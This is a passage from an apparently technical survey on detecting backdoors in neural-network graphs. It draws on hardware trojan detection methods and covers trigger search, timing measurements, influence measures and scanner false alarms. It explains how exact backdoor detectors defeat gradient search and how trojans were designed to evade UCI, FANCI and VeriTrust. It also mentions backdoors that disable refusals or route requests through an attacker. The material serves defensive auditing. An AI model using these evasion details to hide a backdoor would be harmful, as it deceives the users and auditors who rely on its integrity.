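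The search uses gradients, which measure how a slight change to each pixel would affect the target class's score. The program changes the pixels in the direction that should raise the score most, and repeats this until it finds a pattern that works.

Newer versions are faster and cover more types of model. *InverTune* (2025) reconstructs triggers in models that link pictures and text, usually within a few hundred steps. *CSO-LLM* (2026) does the same for language models and shows that the difficulty depends strongly on the trigger's length. On one model, an older method used for comparison recovered a one-token trigger in all 10 cases, but for the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously" it recovered at most 8 of 30 tokens.

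The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a US government research programme in which teams competed to identify backdoored models. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), trigger reconstruction achieved acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 in a 2022 round on object detection but 0.71 in a 2024 round on network data. The report warns that the approach assumes a small, consistent trigger and struggles when several triggers lead to the same label.

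An exact architectural backdoor causes a more basic problem because its detector contributes nothing to the gradient, however close the input is to the trigger. Suppose the current input to the four-input model is a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. The first sign operator receives 0.3 and outputs 1. If the program raises a to 0.91, the operator receives 0.29 and still outputs 1. The slope of a sign operator is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. To compute a gradient, the program multiplies the slopes along each path from the input to the output, so a single zero makes the whole product zero.

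The program will still report a change, because it can follow the gradient of the normal part of the network to an ordinary weakness of the classifier. The change will be of ordinary size, so the result would look like that of a clean model.

Some architectural backdoors lack this protection. The checkerboard detector uses smooth functions, whose slopes are nonzero but may be very small far from the trigger. For step functions, the auditor can replace each step with a smooth curve while computing the gradient, or direct the search at the value that enters the step. Both methods require access to the graph and some idea of which operators to target.

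Search methods that do not use gradients avoid the problem of zero slopes, but they still lack feedback. *DeBackdoor* (Childress and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, which only runs the model forwards. It tries many kinds of trigger, such as patches and blended patterns, and improves them using a smoothed measure of how well the attack succeeds. The smoothed measure helps if a partly correct trigger has a partial effect. If the backdoor's detector requires an exact match, a pattern with 299 of 300 values right has the same effect as no pattern.

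### When is an odd output a payload?

Hardware researchers can easily tell whether a test has exposed a trojan when they have a clean design for comparison. Jayasena and Mishra run each test on the clean design and on the one with the trojan, and count any difference between the outputs as a detection. Without a clean design, a tester who activates a rare event must still recognise whether it set off a trojan. In *COVERT*, a language model wrote test programs based on one open processor design, and these programs triggered between 79% and 100% of the rarest events in each module of a different processor. This is a good result for a method that doesn't use a clean design, but it measures only activation.

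To show that a model contains a backdoor, an auditor needs evidence that a particular part of the graph caused the suspicious output and has no ordinary purpose. A wrong answer, or one that changes after a small change to the input, is not enough because clean models produce both.

The most direct check is to run the same input twice, once normally and once with the suspicious value held at its usual level. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 5 and 3, the triggered model answers class 0, but it answers class 1 if the auditor holds v at 0. The auditor then repeats the test with ordinary inputs. If holding v at 0 never changes the output for those, the operators that compute v affect the output only on the inputs found by the search, which is strong evidence of a hidden branch.

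Harmless parts of a model can also be inactive in most tests and change the output when they run, so this behavior alone does not prove malice. For example, a model may contain a step that limits extremely large numbers, or a branch for pictures in which it finds no objects. A backdoor differs in what it does when it runs. Limiting a number that would otherwise cause an overflow has an obvious purpose, whereas raising the score of one class because four inputs have exact values does not.

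The auditor can also add the suspected trigger to many other inputs. A targeted backdoor should produce the same answer each time, while a pattern that exploits a weakness in one picture will usually fail on others. The auditor should also test the same patterns on an unrelated model for the same task. A success rate means little without this baseline, because even the clean model that Ring and Divyanshu tested often gave the attacker's answer.

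General consistency checks are less useful. Metamorphic testing, for example, changes a model in ways that should not affect its behaviour and checks that its outputs stay the same. Clifford and colleagues argue that it would not detect ImpNet, because the test inputs would not contain the trigger.

Some payloads change the scores but not the predicted label. Childress and colleagues warn that current fuzzing methods may miss the triggers for these payloads. With the batch backdoors by Küchler and colleagues, the attacker's request may change another user's answer, so a test that examines one answer at a time can miss the effect. The auditor should therefore compare all the scores for every input in the batch, and any values the model stores for later runs.

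An auditor cannot call a suspicious value harmless just because the search never activated it. If 10,000 random tests never activate the value, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the trigger occurs in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the kind tested, but an attacker would choose a much rarer trigger. A more useful result is a list of the comparisons, branches and unusual values that the tests never reached, because each still needs an explanation.

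## Measuring running time, power and memory use

Tests can expose a hardware trojan only if one of them activates it. Side-channel methods instead measure the power that a trojan's gates draw and the delay they add to nearby signals. Both effects occur even while the trojan is inactive, so an engineer can look for them without knowing the trigger. A trigger detector in a model graph also takes time and memory on ordinary inputs, so the same approach might work on models.

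### Fingerprints of clean chips

*Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) proposed measuring a few chips from a batch and then taking them apart to confirm that they contain no trojans. The measurements, which can include power, temperature and electromagnetic emission, form a fingerprint of the design. Statistical tests then compare the remaining chips with this fingerprint. In power simulations, the method found trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit.

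Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, point out that detecting trojans from power use works best when the trojan is fairly large and the chips differ little from each other. They measured delays instead, because a tiny trojan hardly changes the power use of a whole chip, but one extra gate can noticeably slow the path it is on.

Researchers simulated 990 clean copies of an encryption circuit, randomly varying the delays in each copy by up to 7.5% in either direction. With 163 test inputs and 64 outputs, each copy had 10,432 delays. For each output, they reduced each copy's delays to three numbers, plotted these as a point in three-dimensional space, and computed the smallest convex shape containing all the clean points. A chip is suspicious if its point lies far outside this shape for at least one output.

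Jin and Makris then tested 800 copies with trojans. They detected all 600 that contained a comparator, which made up 0.13% of the circuit. They detected only 36% of the 200 that contained a counter, although the counter was about six times as large. The comparator adds a gate to the path of an existing signal, while the counter only reads a signal and slows it slightly. How the trojan was connected to the circuit therefore mattered more than its size. Jin and Makris did not report how many new clean chips would fail the test.

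Inactive trojans can leave traces in the power use of real hardware. In *PATCH-FFT*, Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026) trained neural networks on power recordings from a programmable chip running AES encryption. For each of eight trojans, a network learned to distinguish the clean circuit from the one with the inactive trojan. Average accuracy was 89.56%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 100% for a trojan whose counter runs continuously, but 77.3% for one that only slightly changes the circuit's leakage current.

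These figures are for known trojans, because each network was trained on recordings of the trojan it had to detect. All the recordings for a given trojan also came from a single chip. When Senevirathne and Rezaei added 20% artificial variation to the test recordings, average accuracy fell to 80.42%.

### Manufacturing variation

Chips made from the same design are never exactly alike. Huang, Bhunia and Mishra, in *Scalable Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis*, cite differences of 30% in delay and 20-fold differences in leakage power for an older manufacturing process. This variation can easily hide the effect of a small trojan.

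Their method, MERS, chooses test inputs that make the trojan's share of the activity larger. It adapts the rare-node tests of MERO to count how often each rare node switches from its usual value to its rare one. It then reorders the inputs to reduce switching in the rest of the circuit. The measure of success is the trojan's relative activity:

```
relative activity = extra switches caused by the trojan / switches in the clean circuit
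```

Lyu and Mishra give a small example circuit with five inputs in *Efficient Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis*. Changing the input from 11100 to 10100 makes four signals switch in the clean circuit and seven in the circuit with the trojan. The three extra switches divided by the clean circuit's four give a relative activity of 75%. Changing the last bit of 11100 instead does not reveal the trojan, because the same number of signals switch in both circuits.

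In larger circuits, the rest of the design switches much more. For trojans with eight trigger conditions, MERS roughly doubled the highest relative activity compared with random inputs. On a processor with about 18,000 nodes, Huang and colleagues also divided the design into regions and tested each one separately. This raised the average relative activity from 0.06% to 0.64%, which is still far too little to detect if chips differ by 10%.

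Lyu and Mishra searched for pairs of inputs that differ in only a few bits, so that most of the circuit does not switch. They compared their method with MERS on six circuits, counting a trojan as detected if its relative activity exceeded 10%.

| Method | Average relative activity | Trojans detected |
|---|---|---|
| MERS with reordering | 1.4% | 0% |
| Similar input pairs | 32.4% | 79% |

Both studies counted switches in simulations rather than measuring real current. The improvement also depends partly on activating the trojan. In the five-input example, two of the three extra switches are the trigger's output and the signal that the payload changes. Lyu and Mishra start from MERO's inputs because fully or partly activating the trigger makes the trojan more visible. Their method therefore loses some of the original advantage of side channels, that the engineer does not have to find the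 trigger.

### Electromagnetic methods without a clean chip

Fingerprinting needs clean chips, and both test generators start from a clean design. In 2026, Tahghigh and Salmani published three methods of looking for signs of a trojan in the electromagnetic emissions of the suspect chip alone. They tested all three on AES encryption circuits.

*Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a method for detecting trojans that are always active. It divides each electromagnetic recording into time windows, measures the strength of each frequency and fits a statistical model that groups similar measurements. Tahghigh and Salmani expected the number of groups in a clean circuit to change with the window length, because different lengths capture different phases of the encryption. They expected a trojan's constant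 signal to make the number more stable. They collected 500 recordings with a trojan and 500 without. With the trojan, the typical number of groups was lower and settled at about three for medium windows.

Tahghigh and Salmani's *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026) tested a trojan based on the same public design, but this time the number of groups stayed near the maximum of ten. For a second trojan, a ring of 101 gates that switches continuously, the number started high and declined as the windows became longer. The later paper therefore relies mainly on how often the number reaches the maximum and how much it varies between runs.

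Neither paper reports a detection rate. The trojan from the same public design produced unusually few groups in one experiment and unusually many in the other. The researchers could tell that both counts were abnormal because they had a clean circuit to compare with, but an engineer with only the suspect chip would not know how many groups to expect.

The third method, in Tahghigh and Salmani's *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026), looks for trojans that activate during the measurements. It turns each recording into an image of frequency over time, extracts features with a neural network and sorts the recordings into groups. It treats the largest group as normal. It flags the chip as suspicious if a second group is clearly different and the recordings have an average probability of at least 20% of being abnormal.

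The method flagged all four trojans and passed the clean circuit, but the trojans activated far more often than a careful attacker would allow. One stayed active for about half of the 1,000 encryptions. For another, the activations listed in the paper add up to only 106 encryptions, but the method classified 21% of the recordings as abnormal, just above the limit. If it had sorted them correctly, the share would have been about 11% and the chip would have passed. A trojan that activates once in a million encryptions would almost certainly pass too.

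### The running time of a trigger detector

Two copies of a model file are identical, so an auditor does not have to account for manufacturing variation. If the graph has no control flow, every operator runs on every input, so the trigger detector adds to the running time whether or not the trigger is present.

When a backdoor uses an *If* operator, the graph computes the condition for every input, so the trigger detector always adds to running time, power and memory use. Measurements on ordinary inputs do not include the payload, because its branch does not run. With an arithmetic condition, the payload also runs on every input and adds to all three measurements.

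Langford and colleagues measured how much each of their twelve backdoor types slowed down ResNet-18:

| Path of the signal and goal | Detector made of operators only | Detector with stored constants |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, targeted | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Separate, untargeted | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Shared, targeted | 11,380% | 4.5% |
| Shared, untargeted | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Interleaved, targeted | 7.7% | 6.2% |
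| Interleaved, untargeted | 8.0% | 6.4% |

Eleven of the twelve backdoors added between 3.5% and 8.0% to the model's running time. The other made the model more than a hundred times slower and used an unusually large amount of memory, so any user would notice it. The paper gives the median increase as 5.4%, but the median of the values in the table is 5.7%. Among the eleven, the interleaved backdoors slowed the model most. Langford and colleagues consider this kind potentially very difficult to detect, which is a reason to measure running time, but they also describe the compiled graph as one of the clearest places to look for it.

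The percentages come from a fairly small network that classifies small images. A detector that reads only a few values would take up a much smaller share of a large model's running time.

### Why noise is not the main problem

Running times vary slightly from run to run, but repetition reduces the uncertainty. Suppose a single measurement has a standard deviation of 2%, and the auditor averages 100 independent runs. The standard error, which is the typical error of the average, is then:

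```
2% / √100 = 0.2%
```

An overhead of 3.5% is 17.5 times this standard error, so an auditor who knew exactly how long the clean model takes would easily detect it. If the auditor had to time a clean copy in the same way, both averages would contain some error, but the overhead would still be about 12 times the standard error of the difference.

Repeating the measurement also helps reveal smaller detectors. Suppose a model runs for 10 milliseconds and a backdoor adds 24 operators that take a microsecond each. The overhead is 0.24%, which is hard to distinguish from noise after 100 runs but is 12 standard errors after 10,000. The auditor also has to prevent slow changes, such as the processor heating up, because repetition does not average them out.

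The main problem is that the auditor usually doesn't know how long the clean model should take. The next table shows how this uncertainty affects detection of a 3.5% overhead. It treats the uncertainty as another independent error, with the standard deviation in the first column.

| Uncertainty about the clean running time | Size of the overhead after 100 runs | After 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 standard errors | 175 standard errors |
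| 1% | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With an uncertainty of 5%, the overhead is too small to detect, even with more runs. This uncertainty is plausible because versions of a model without a backdoor can differ considerably. For instance, the compiler by Kumar and Jha removed roughly a fifth of the nodes, and such changes can easily affect the running time by more than a few percent. Comparing several downloads of the suspect file would not help, because they all contain the same operators.

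The auditor could instead time a standard implementation of the declared architecture, but comparing its graph directly with the suspect model's graph is more informative because it identifies the extra operators, not just a slowdown.

MERS does not solve this problem either. In hardware, it works because a gate uses most of its power when its value changes, so the choice of input affects the trojan's share of the activity. But most operators in a model graph take about the same time whatever numbers they process, so an input that comes close to the trigger does not make the backdoor's trigger detector noticeably slower.

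### When measurement adds information

An auditor who can read the graph can calculate its cost without running it. For example, a common type of layer in image classifiers combines 64 input channels into 64 output channels, using a 3-by-3 window at each of 56 × 56 positions:

```
64 × 64 × 3 × 3 × 56 × 56 = 115,605,504 multiplications
```

The auditor can make the same calculation for every operator whose tensor sizes are known, and add up the memory used by the weights and other stored constants. Unlike a measurement, the calculation has no noise, and it shows how much each operator contributes to the total. The auditor can also see operators that run too quickly to affect the running time noticeably. The auditor therefore learns nothing more about what an open graph computes by measuring time, power or memory.

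A neural network's graph is easier to inspect than a finished chip, which engineers measure because they cannot easily see its gates. Langford and colleagues timed their backdoors to compare the speed of different designs, but none of the defences they propose uses timing. Their recommendations include inspecting the compiled graph.

Measurement can still help when the auditor cannot see what runs, for example when the runtime, the program that executes the graph, is suspect. The auditor can run the same audited graph on the suspect runtime and on a trusted one, using the same machine, so that the trusted runtime provides the missing baseline. The measurements should come from an external clock or power meter, because a malicious runtime could report false times. Even a runtime that has not been tampered with may be slower for ordinary reasons, so a difference only justifies a closer look.

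Memory use also helps in this comparison because it usually varies less between runs than running time does. A runtime that secretly computes a second output has to store it somewhere. But many runtimes reserve memory in large blocks, so a small detector might not increase the total.

The auditor of a compiled model may have the source graph but no readable version of the final program, as with ImpNet, the malicious compiler described earlier. The auditor can compile the source graph again with a trusted compiler and compare the running times. The two compilers must use the same settings and optimisations, because a harmless difference of 5% would hide most of the overheads that Langford and colleagues measured. If the source graph is missing too, the auditor again has no baseline.

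A compiled model can be tested without a clean version by comparing its running times on different inputs. If the declared architecture has no control flow, inputs of the same size should take about the same time. An input that repeatedly takes longer than others may have activated a hidden branch. Like the third electromagnetic method, this test works only if one of the inputs activates the branch. It would also miss a backdoor made entirely of arithmetic, which takes the same time on every input.

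Timing a remote service is harder still. The auditor does not know which hardware the service uses, and the response time includes network delays and waiting for other users' requests. A change in the provider's equipment could easily hide a detector that adds 3.5%. Timing is more likely to reveal a payload that contacts another computer. The backdoor in Phi-4, for example, sends web requests through the attacker's server, which takes extra time. An auditor who controls the destination website could time the same request with and without the model, but checking which address the request came from would identify the detour more reliably.

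## Searching a model graph for suspicious structure

Hidden logic must be able to change the output but have no effect in ordinary use. Several hardware methods assume that this combination is visible in the circuit itself. If it is, an engineer can find a trojan without knowing the trigger or having a clean design to compare against. The same should be true of a model graph, where the auditor can read every operator.

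### Logic that changes nothing during tests

A simple search would look for lines of a chip's design code that no test ever runs. Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, give an example that defeats it. Two control bits choose between a correct value and an attack value, by way of two intermediate signals, X and Y:

| Control bits | X | Y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
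| 0, 0 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 0, 1 | Correct | Attack | Correct |
| 1, 0 | Attack | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 1 | Attack | Attack | Attack |

Tests of the first three rows give the right output each time and run every line of the code, so code coverage would be 100%.

Hicks and colleagues therefore compare values instead of counting lines. Their method, unused circuit identification (UCI), has three steps:

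1. List every pair of signals in which the second depends on the first, directly or through other gates.
2. Run the chip's existing tests and delete a pair as soon as its two signals differ.
3. Flag the logic between any two signals that never differed.

In the example, the third test rules out X, which differs from the output, and the second test rules out Y. The correct value and the output agree in all three tests, so UCI flags the logic between them, because a plain wire in its place would have passed the same tests.

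Hicks and colleagues tried this on an open-source processor, Leon3, with three attacks built in. One gave an ordinary program full control of the machine after a secret sequence of instructions. The researchers replaced each flagged piece of logic with a wire and added a check that calls software whenever the removed logic would have changed the result. This stopped all three attacks, and the processor could resume normal work after two of them. The software computes the correct result for harmless circuitry that UCI has removed by mistake, so a false alarm usually only slows the processor somewhat.

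### Inputs with almost no influence

FANCI, a tool from Columbia University, looks for wires that almost never affect the signals they feed. It needs no tests. For each input of a piece of logic, it computes a control value from the truth table, which lists the output for every combination of inputs:

```
control value = rows in which flipping the input changes the output / all rows
```

Zhang, Yuan and Xu (2014), in *DeTrust*, illustrate this with a circuit that normally outputs "d1 AND d2". When the trigger inputs t1 and t2 are both 1, it outputs d2 alone. Four inputs give sixteen rows:

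| Input | Rows in which flipping it changes the output | Control value |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | 2 | 0.125 |
| t2 | 2 | 0.125 |
| d1 | 6 | 0.375 |
| d2 | 10 | 0.625 |

Flipping t1 changes the output only if t2 is 1, d1 is 0 and d2 is 1, so its control value is low. FANCI combines the control values for each signal, for instance by taking their average (here 0.3125), and flags the signal if the result is below a threshold.

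Real triggers have many more inputs. If a trojan waits for a 40-bit counter to reach one particular number, each bit has a control value on the order of one in a trillion. FANCI cannot go through a truth table that large, so it samples the rows. Zhang and colleagues sampled 32,768. A sample of that size would almost never activate the trojan, but it is large enough to show that an input has no visible effect. Making a trigger rarer therefore makes it easier for FANCI to flag, even though tests are less likely to activate it.

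VeriTrust, another method from the same period, combines tests with logical simplification. In the circuit above, ordinary tests never set t1 and t2 to 1 together, so four of the sixteen rows in the truth table never occur. VeriTrust allows the output to take any value in those rows and checks which inputs the circuit still needs. "d1 AND d2" fits all the other rows, so t1 and t2 are redundant, and VeriTrust flags them as possible trigger inputs. It also flags harmless inputs if the tests leave out some of the circuit's normal functions.

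Both tools flagged every trojan in Trust-Hub, a public collection that many hardware researchers use. FANCI also did well against opponents who knew how it worked. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods for Malicious Circuit* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which research groups from several continents hid backdoors in designs they chose. FANCI's developers had about three days to analyse the designs and spent roughly an hour on each by hand. They caught all the stealthy backdoors, including one triggered by a 66-bit code.

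FANCI missed most of the backdoors that were frequently active, because it looks only for inactive logic. Basic testing should find many of these, and Waksman and colleagues recommend using it together with FANCI. FANCI also worked less well on designs with a register (a small memory that holds a value until the next clock cycle) between almost every pair of gates, because its analysis mostly stopped at registers.

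### Trojans designed to pass these searches

In *Defeating UCI*, published a year after UCI appeared, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues searched systematically for small circuits that UCI would miss. Each circuit had to have two trigger inputs, behave normally in every test without the trigger, misbehave when the trigger is present, and contain no pair of signals that always agree. They found 2,317 such circuits, the smallest with only two gates. The malicious function in these circuits shares gates with the normal one, so no part of the circuit is idle during tests.

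They then built such a circuit into the Leon3 processor. The modified processor passed the official certification tests, and UCI did not flag the circuit. The researchers had to add one test containing the trigger instruction, because UCI would otherwise have detected that two signals never changed. They argue that an attacker could avoid adding a test by choosing a trigger instruction that the tests already use.

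More thorough testing does not help UCI. A test can only delete pairs from the list of suspects, so each additional test makes it easier for a trojan to escape detection, unless the test activates the trojan. Sturton and colleagues also point out a more general difficulty. If every input affects the output in normal use, and one combination of inputs produces an unwanted result, only a specification can show that the result is unwanted.

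*DeTrust* also defeated FANCI and VeriTrust, a tool its three authors had helped develop. It spreads the trigger over several clock cycles, so that each block of logic between registers contains only a few trigger inputs, and mixes parts of the trigger with normal functions. FANCI gives the trojan's signals scores of around 0.1, far above its suggested threshold of 0.001. In five circuits with up to 143,172 gates, a threshold high enough to catch the trojan also flagged 30.8% to 44.1% of the harmless signals. UCI and VeriTrust missed all ten trojans that Zhang and colleagues modified in this way.

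Analysing several clock cycles together would make such a trigger visible again. But according to Zhang and colleagues, this takes too much computation for large circuits and causes many more false alarms, because ordinary inputs also have less influence as the amount of logic grows.

Other researchers have trained machine-learning models to recognise trojans from labelled examples. These detectors don't need handwritten rules, but they learn from trojans that somebody has already designed. Pan and Mishra designed trojans to evade them.

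### Measuring influence in a model graph

In the four-input model from the worked example, the detector's result v is 1 only for the input 1, 0, 0, 0. Flipping any one input changes v in two of the sixteen rows, so each input has a control value of 0.125. This is far above FANCI's suggested threshold. For a detector that requires an exact pattern of k bits, the control value of each bit is:

```
2 / 2^k
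```

The influence measure falls below 0.001 once the pattern has eleven bits. A ten-bit pattern has only 1,024 possible values, so an auditor who can set those bits directly can try them all. For exact bit patterns, the measure therefore starts to work at about the length where trying every value becomes tedious.

The auditor should measure each input's influence across the whole detector, because a single two-input AND gate gives each input a control value of 0.5, which looks normal. FANCI follows the logic back to the nearest registers, but an ONNX graph has no registers, so an auditor can trace a value all the way back to the model's input, even if an attacker spreads the detector over many layers. A language model's cache is an exception because it carries values from one run to the next, much as a register does. An attacker could use it to spread a trigger over several tokens, so the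 auditor should analyse several runs together.

Real-valued signals require a different definition, because the auditor can't flip a number such as 0.37. One possibility is to take an intermediate value s, replace it with the value it has for another input, and see whether the output changes:

```
influence of s = share of trials in which replacing s changes the output by more than ε
```

This definition is an adaptation for model graphs, not part of FANCI, and the auditor must first choose which output to observe, among other choices. Replacing one value in a large network rarely changes the predicted class, so a measure based on classes would flag most of the graph. The scores are more useful because replacing most ordinary values changes them at least slightly. In the worked example, v is 0 for all ordinary inputs, so replacing one 0 with another changes nothing and v's influence is exactly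 zero.

The tolerance ε should be just large enough to ignore rounding errors. A larger one could make an ordinary value with a small effect look inactive. But with a small ε, a detector that is only approximately zero on ordinary inputs, like the checkerboard detector, may look active. The auditor should therefore record how large the changes are as well as how often they occur.

A sample of inputs that is too narrow will produce false alarms. For example, if it contains only daytime pictures, parts of the network that respond to headlights may have no influence on the output. If the sample contains the trigger, the backdoor will look active and will probably be exposed.

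UCI may be even easier to adapt. On ordinary inputs, the final output in *DeepPayload* should equal the normal output. A program that compares each tensor with later tensors of the same shape would find this match and flag the operators in between. In the worked example, it would find that in every test without the trigger, the score of class 0 is the same before and after the last four operators.

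The comparison works best for exact detectors, which change nothing until the trigger appears. It will also flag harmless steps, such as a limit on large numbers that the test inputs never reach. The circuits by Sturton and colleagues show that it could fail if an attacker merges the payload with a useful calculation, because then no value stays unchanged and the program has nothing to match. The hardware results are from logic gates and don't measure how often either method would detect a backdoor in a neural network.

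### Rules about where operators may appear

Langford and colleagues propose several rules based on knowledge of neural networks. The most useful one relies on the fact that a detector designed to survive retraining can read only a few values, such as the raw input or the final output. The auditor can trace each of these values through the graph and check every operator that uses it before it reaches a trainable layer.

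In the worked example, the raw input goes only to the model's first layer, which has trainable weights, and to subtractions that belong to the detector. The subtractions need an explanation. In a language model, the token numbers normally go to a table that turns each one into a list of values. An operator that compares token numbers with a stored number could be checking for a secret word, although some models make the same comparison to ignore padding.

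This shortcut does not work if the user runs the model with the weights it came with, because the attacker can then find out what any internal value means. For example, HiddenLayer's backdoor for German shepherds depended on what the model had recognised, and the one that switched off refusals used a direction in a language model's internal values. For such a model, the auditor has to examine the whole graph.

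Langford and colleagues also suggest forbidding long chains of operators without weights. The detector in the worked example consists of 18 such operators, so the rule would catch it. But some useful functions have the same form. Mish, an activation function that they mention as an exception, multiplies x by tanh(ln(1 + e^x)). Many ONNX files also write layer normalisation, a standard step in language models, as a chain of subtractions, averages, a square root and a division. An auditor would need a list of approved formulas and would have to check that each such chain in the model matches one exactly, including its constants. The rule can still miss a detector that has its own weights, such as the small trained network in *DeepPayload*.

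A list of forbidden gates is much weaker. It would have to include the 1,067 exact NAND gates mentioned earlier, and the number of possible gates grows exponentially as more operations are allowed. One approximate gate that Langford and colleagues found is:

```
cos(tan(min(a, sinh(b))))
```

It gives 1 if either input is 0, and 0.013 if both are 1. A blocklist of sign operators and subtractions would not include it.

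The auditor could instead feed zeros and ones into each small group of operators and see whether it behaves like a logic gate. This would detect the formula above, but it would also flag much of an ordinary network, because on zeros and ones multiplication behaves like AND and taking a maximum behaves like OR. The auditor would still have to find out what the operators do together.

Another proposal is to forbid hypernetworks, which compute the weights of another network while they run. An attacker could use one to reprogram the other network completely, and an audit of that network's stored weights would not reveal this. The ban is easy for a user who doesn't need a hypernetwork, but it rules out a legitimate design.

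### What commercial scanners flag

Protect AI, a security company that is now part of Palo Alto Networks, has scanned public models for architectural backdoors since late 2024. Childress and colleagues cite a progress report on the first six months of its scanner, Guardian, which examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. These figures cover all kinds of threat, so they do not show how many models had a suspicious graph.

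According to Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, an architectural backdoor is typically "a parallel path from model input to model output" that normal inputs do not activate. JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* gives a similar description that includes hidden layers and conditional paths. Neither description includes a detection rule or a false-alarm rate.

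A scanner can reasonably look for parallel paths, but one that looked for nothing else would miss many backdoors. Langford and colleagues built twelve types, and only four use a completely separate path. The other eight send the signal partly or entirely through the model's normal layers.

Such a scanner would also flag harmless models. Langford and colleagues point out that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor but is benign. Architectures found by automated search would probably also cause false alarms, because they often contain unusual connections and unexplained constants.

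Guardian flagged SoccerTwos, a model that plays a simple football game, as suspicious because of an architectural backdoor. Childress and colleagues knew of no public analysis showing that anyone could trigger the hidden branches in the flagged models, so they treat these branches as suspicious structures, not confirmed attacks.

The other is a robotics model from NVIDIA. Palo Alto Networks' July 2026 database entry, *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, lists the threat as "ONNX Model Contains Architectural Backdoor" and the result as "Suspicious". It doesn't identify a trigger or the operators involved, so an auditor checking the finding has to search the graph from scratch.

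Both models could have harmless parallel paths. Game-playing models often receive a list of legal moves and use it to block illegal ones just before the output. This creates a short path from an input to the output that bypasses most of the network. A robot controller may accept several kinds of command, process each in its own branch and select one of the results. These explanations are inferences from how such models commonly work, not findings about the two files.

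Measuring how much each branch influences the output could distinguish many of these legitimate branches from backdoors. A list of allowed moves changes the output whenever it blocks a move the model would have preferred, and a branch for one kind of command affects the output whenever a user gives that command. A backdoor's branch should have no effect on the output for any ordinary input. An auditor could therefore first examine the flagged paths that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

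False alarms matter because backdoored models are probably rare. In a collection of a million clean models and 100 backdoored ones, a scanner that caught every backdoor but wrongly flagged 1% of the clean models would report 10,100 models. About 99% of those reports would be false. Palo Alto Networks advises users to view a flagged model in Netron, a free graph viewer, or to contact the model's creator, but viewing the graph will help only if the user can recognise a backdoor in it.

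### Human and chatbot reviewers

Langford and colleagues tested whether people can recognise a backdoor in a model's source code. They recruited eleven participants from a university's computer science department, including five undergraduates and five doctoral candidates. Participants first compared pairs of models without knowing that some had backdoors. They preferred the backdoored model in a third of the comparisons, mostly for reasons such as familiarity or coding style.

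In the second part, they knew that a model might contain a backdoor and had two minutes to point out anything suspicious. The results varied widely between models:

| Backdoored model | Reviews | Backdoor found |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 |
| Swin Transformer | 6 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 |

The rows add up to 11 backdoors found in 30 reviews, which matches the 37% the paper reports. But the paper's table gives the total as 10, and its text gives the result as 10 out of 55. The 55 apparently includes 25 reviews of clean models, which had no backdoor to find. Participants suspected a harmless component in 10 of those 25 reviews.

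Participants most often wrongly suspected a standard piece of code that downloads pretrained weights, followed by a step that rescales images with fixed numbers. They were relying on experience with ordinary software, where an unfamiliar download or an unexplained constant is often a bad sign.

The backdoor in the Swin Transformer used letters from other alphabets that look just like an "x", so the code seemed to use one variable but used several. The code editor displayed a warning, yet only one of six reviews found the backdoor. An exported graph would remove this disguise, because it shows which operator produces each value and which operators use it.

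Langford and colleagues call their results anecdotal because the group was small. Looking at source code for two minutes is also very different from professionally auditing a graph. The study still shows that a quick look at the code is a poor safeguard, even for people who expect a backdoor. Childress and colleagues describe the participants as "professional reviewers", which makes the result sound more general than it is.

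In January 2024, Langford and colleagues also gave the six backdoored models to two chatbots. GPT-3.5 found almost nothing. It noticed one of the look-alike letters but suggested it might be a typo. Google's Bard clearly identified the backdoor in half of the models when the researchers asked whether anything was suspicious, but it often flagged harmless components too. Both chatbots are long obsolete, so the results are only of historical interest. A test of a current AI model should also include clean graphs and let the AI model run the suspect graph and measure intermediate values.

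### Test collections for graph backdoors

The history of hardware trojan detection shows why a search method should be tested on trojans of different designs. FANCI and VeriTrust found every trojan in Trust-Hub, partly because the trojans were so similar. Zhang and colleagues found that every one had an explicit trigger, in which some combination of the payload's inputs occurs only when the trojan is active. VeriTrust searches for exactly this kind of trigger, so its perfect score did not show how it would perform against a different design.

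Model auditors have fewer suitable test collections. Childress and colleagues write that existing ones, such as BackdoorBench, focus mostly on backdoors in data or weights and have limited coverage of graphs. They also state that round 15 of TrojAI, the US government programme described earlier, was the first to contain trojans in the graph itself. This needs to be confirmed in the programme's own documentation before anyone uses that round to test a graph scanner, because the survey is not always reliable on such details. For example, it gives Langford and colleagues' success rate after retraining as 96.2% on ImageNet, while the main text of their paper reports 100% on CIFAR-10.

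A better collection could start with the twelve backdoor types from Langford and colleagues and the finished ONNX files that HiddenLayer described. It should contain at least as many clean graphs, including difficult ones such as YOLOv5 and models with custom activation functions. Otherwise, a scanner that flags every unusual graph would get a perfect score. Some of the backdoors should come from people who know how the scanner works and try to evade it, as in the FANCI contest.

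## Proving that inputs cannot influence what they should not

A search for suspicious structure gives the auditor a list of operators to explain but no guarantee about the rest of the graph. The auditor can also state something the model must never do and prove that no input can make it happen. This requires a rule precise enough for a program to check, so the method's usefulness depends on what rules people can write. The proof doesn't require a clean copy of the model or a list of known backdoors.

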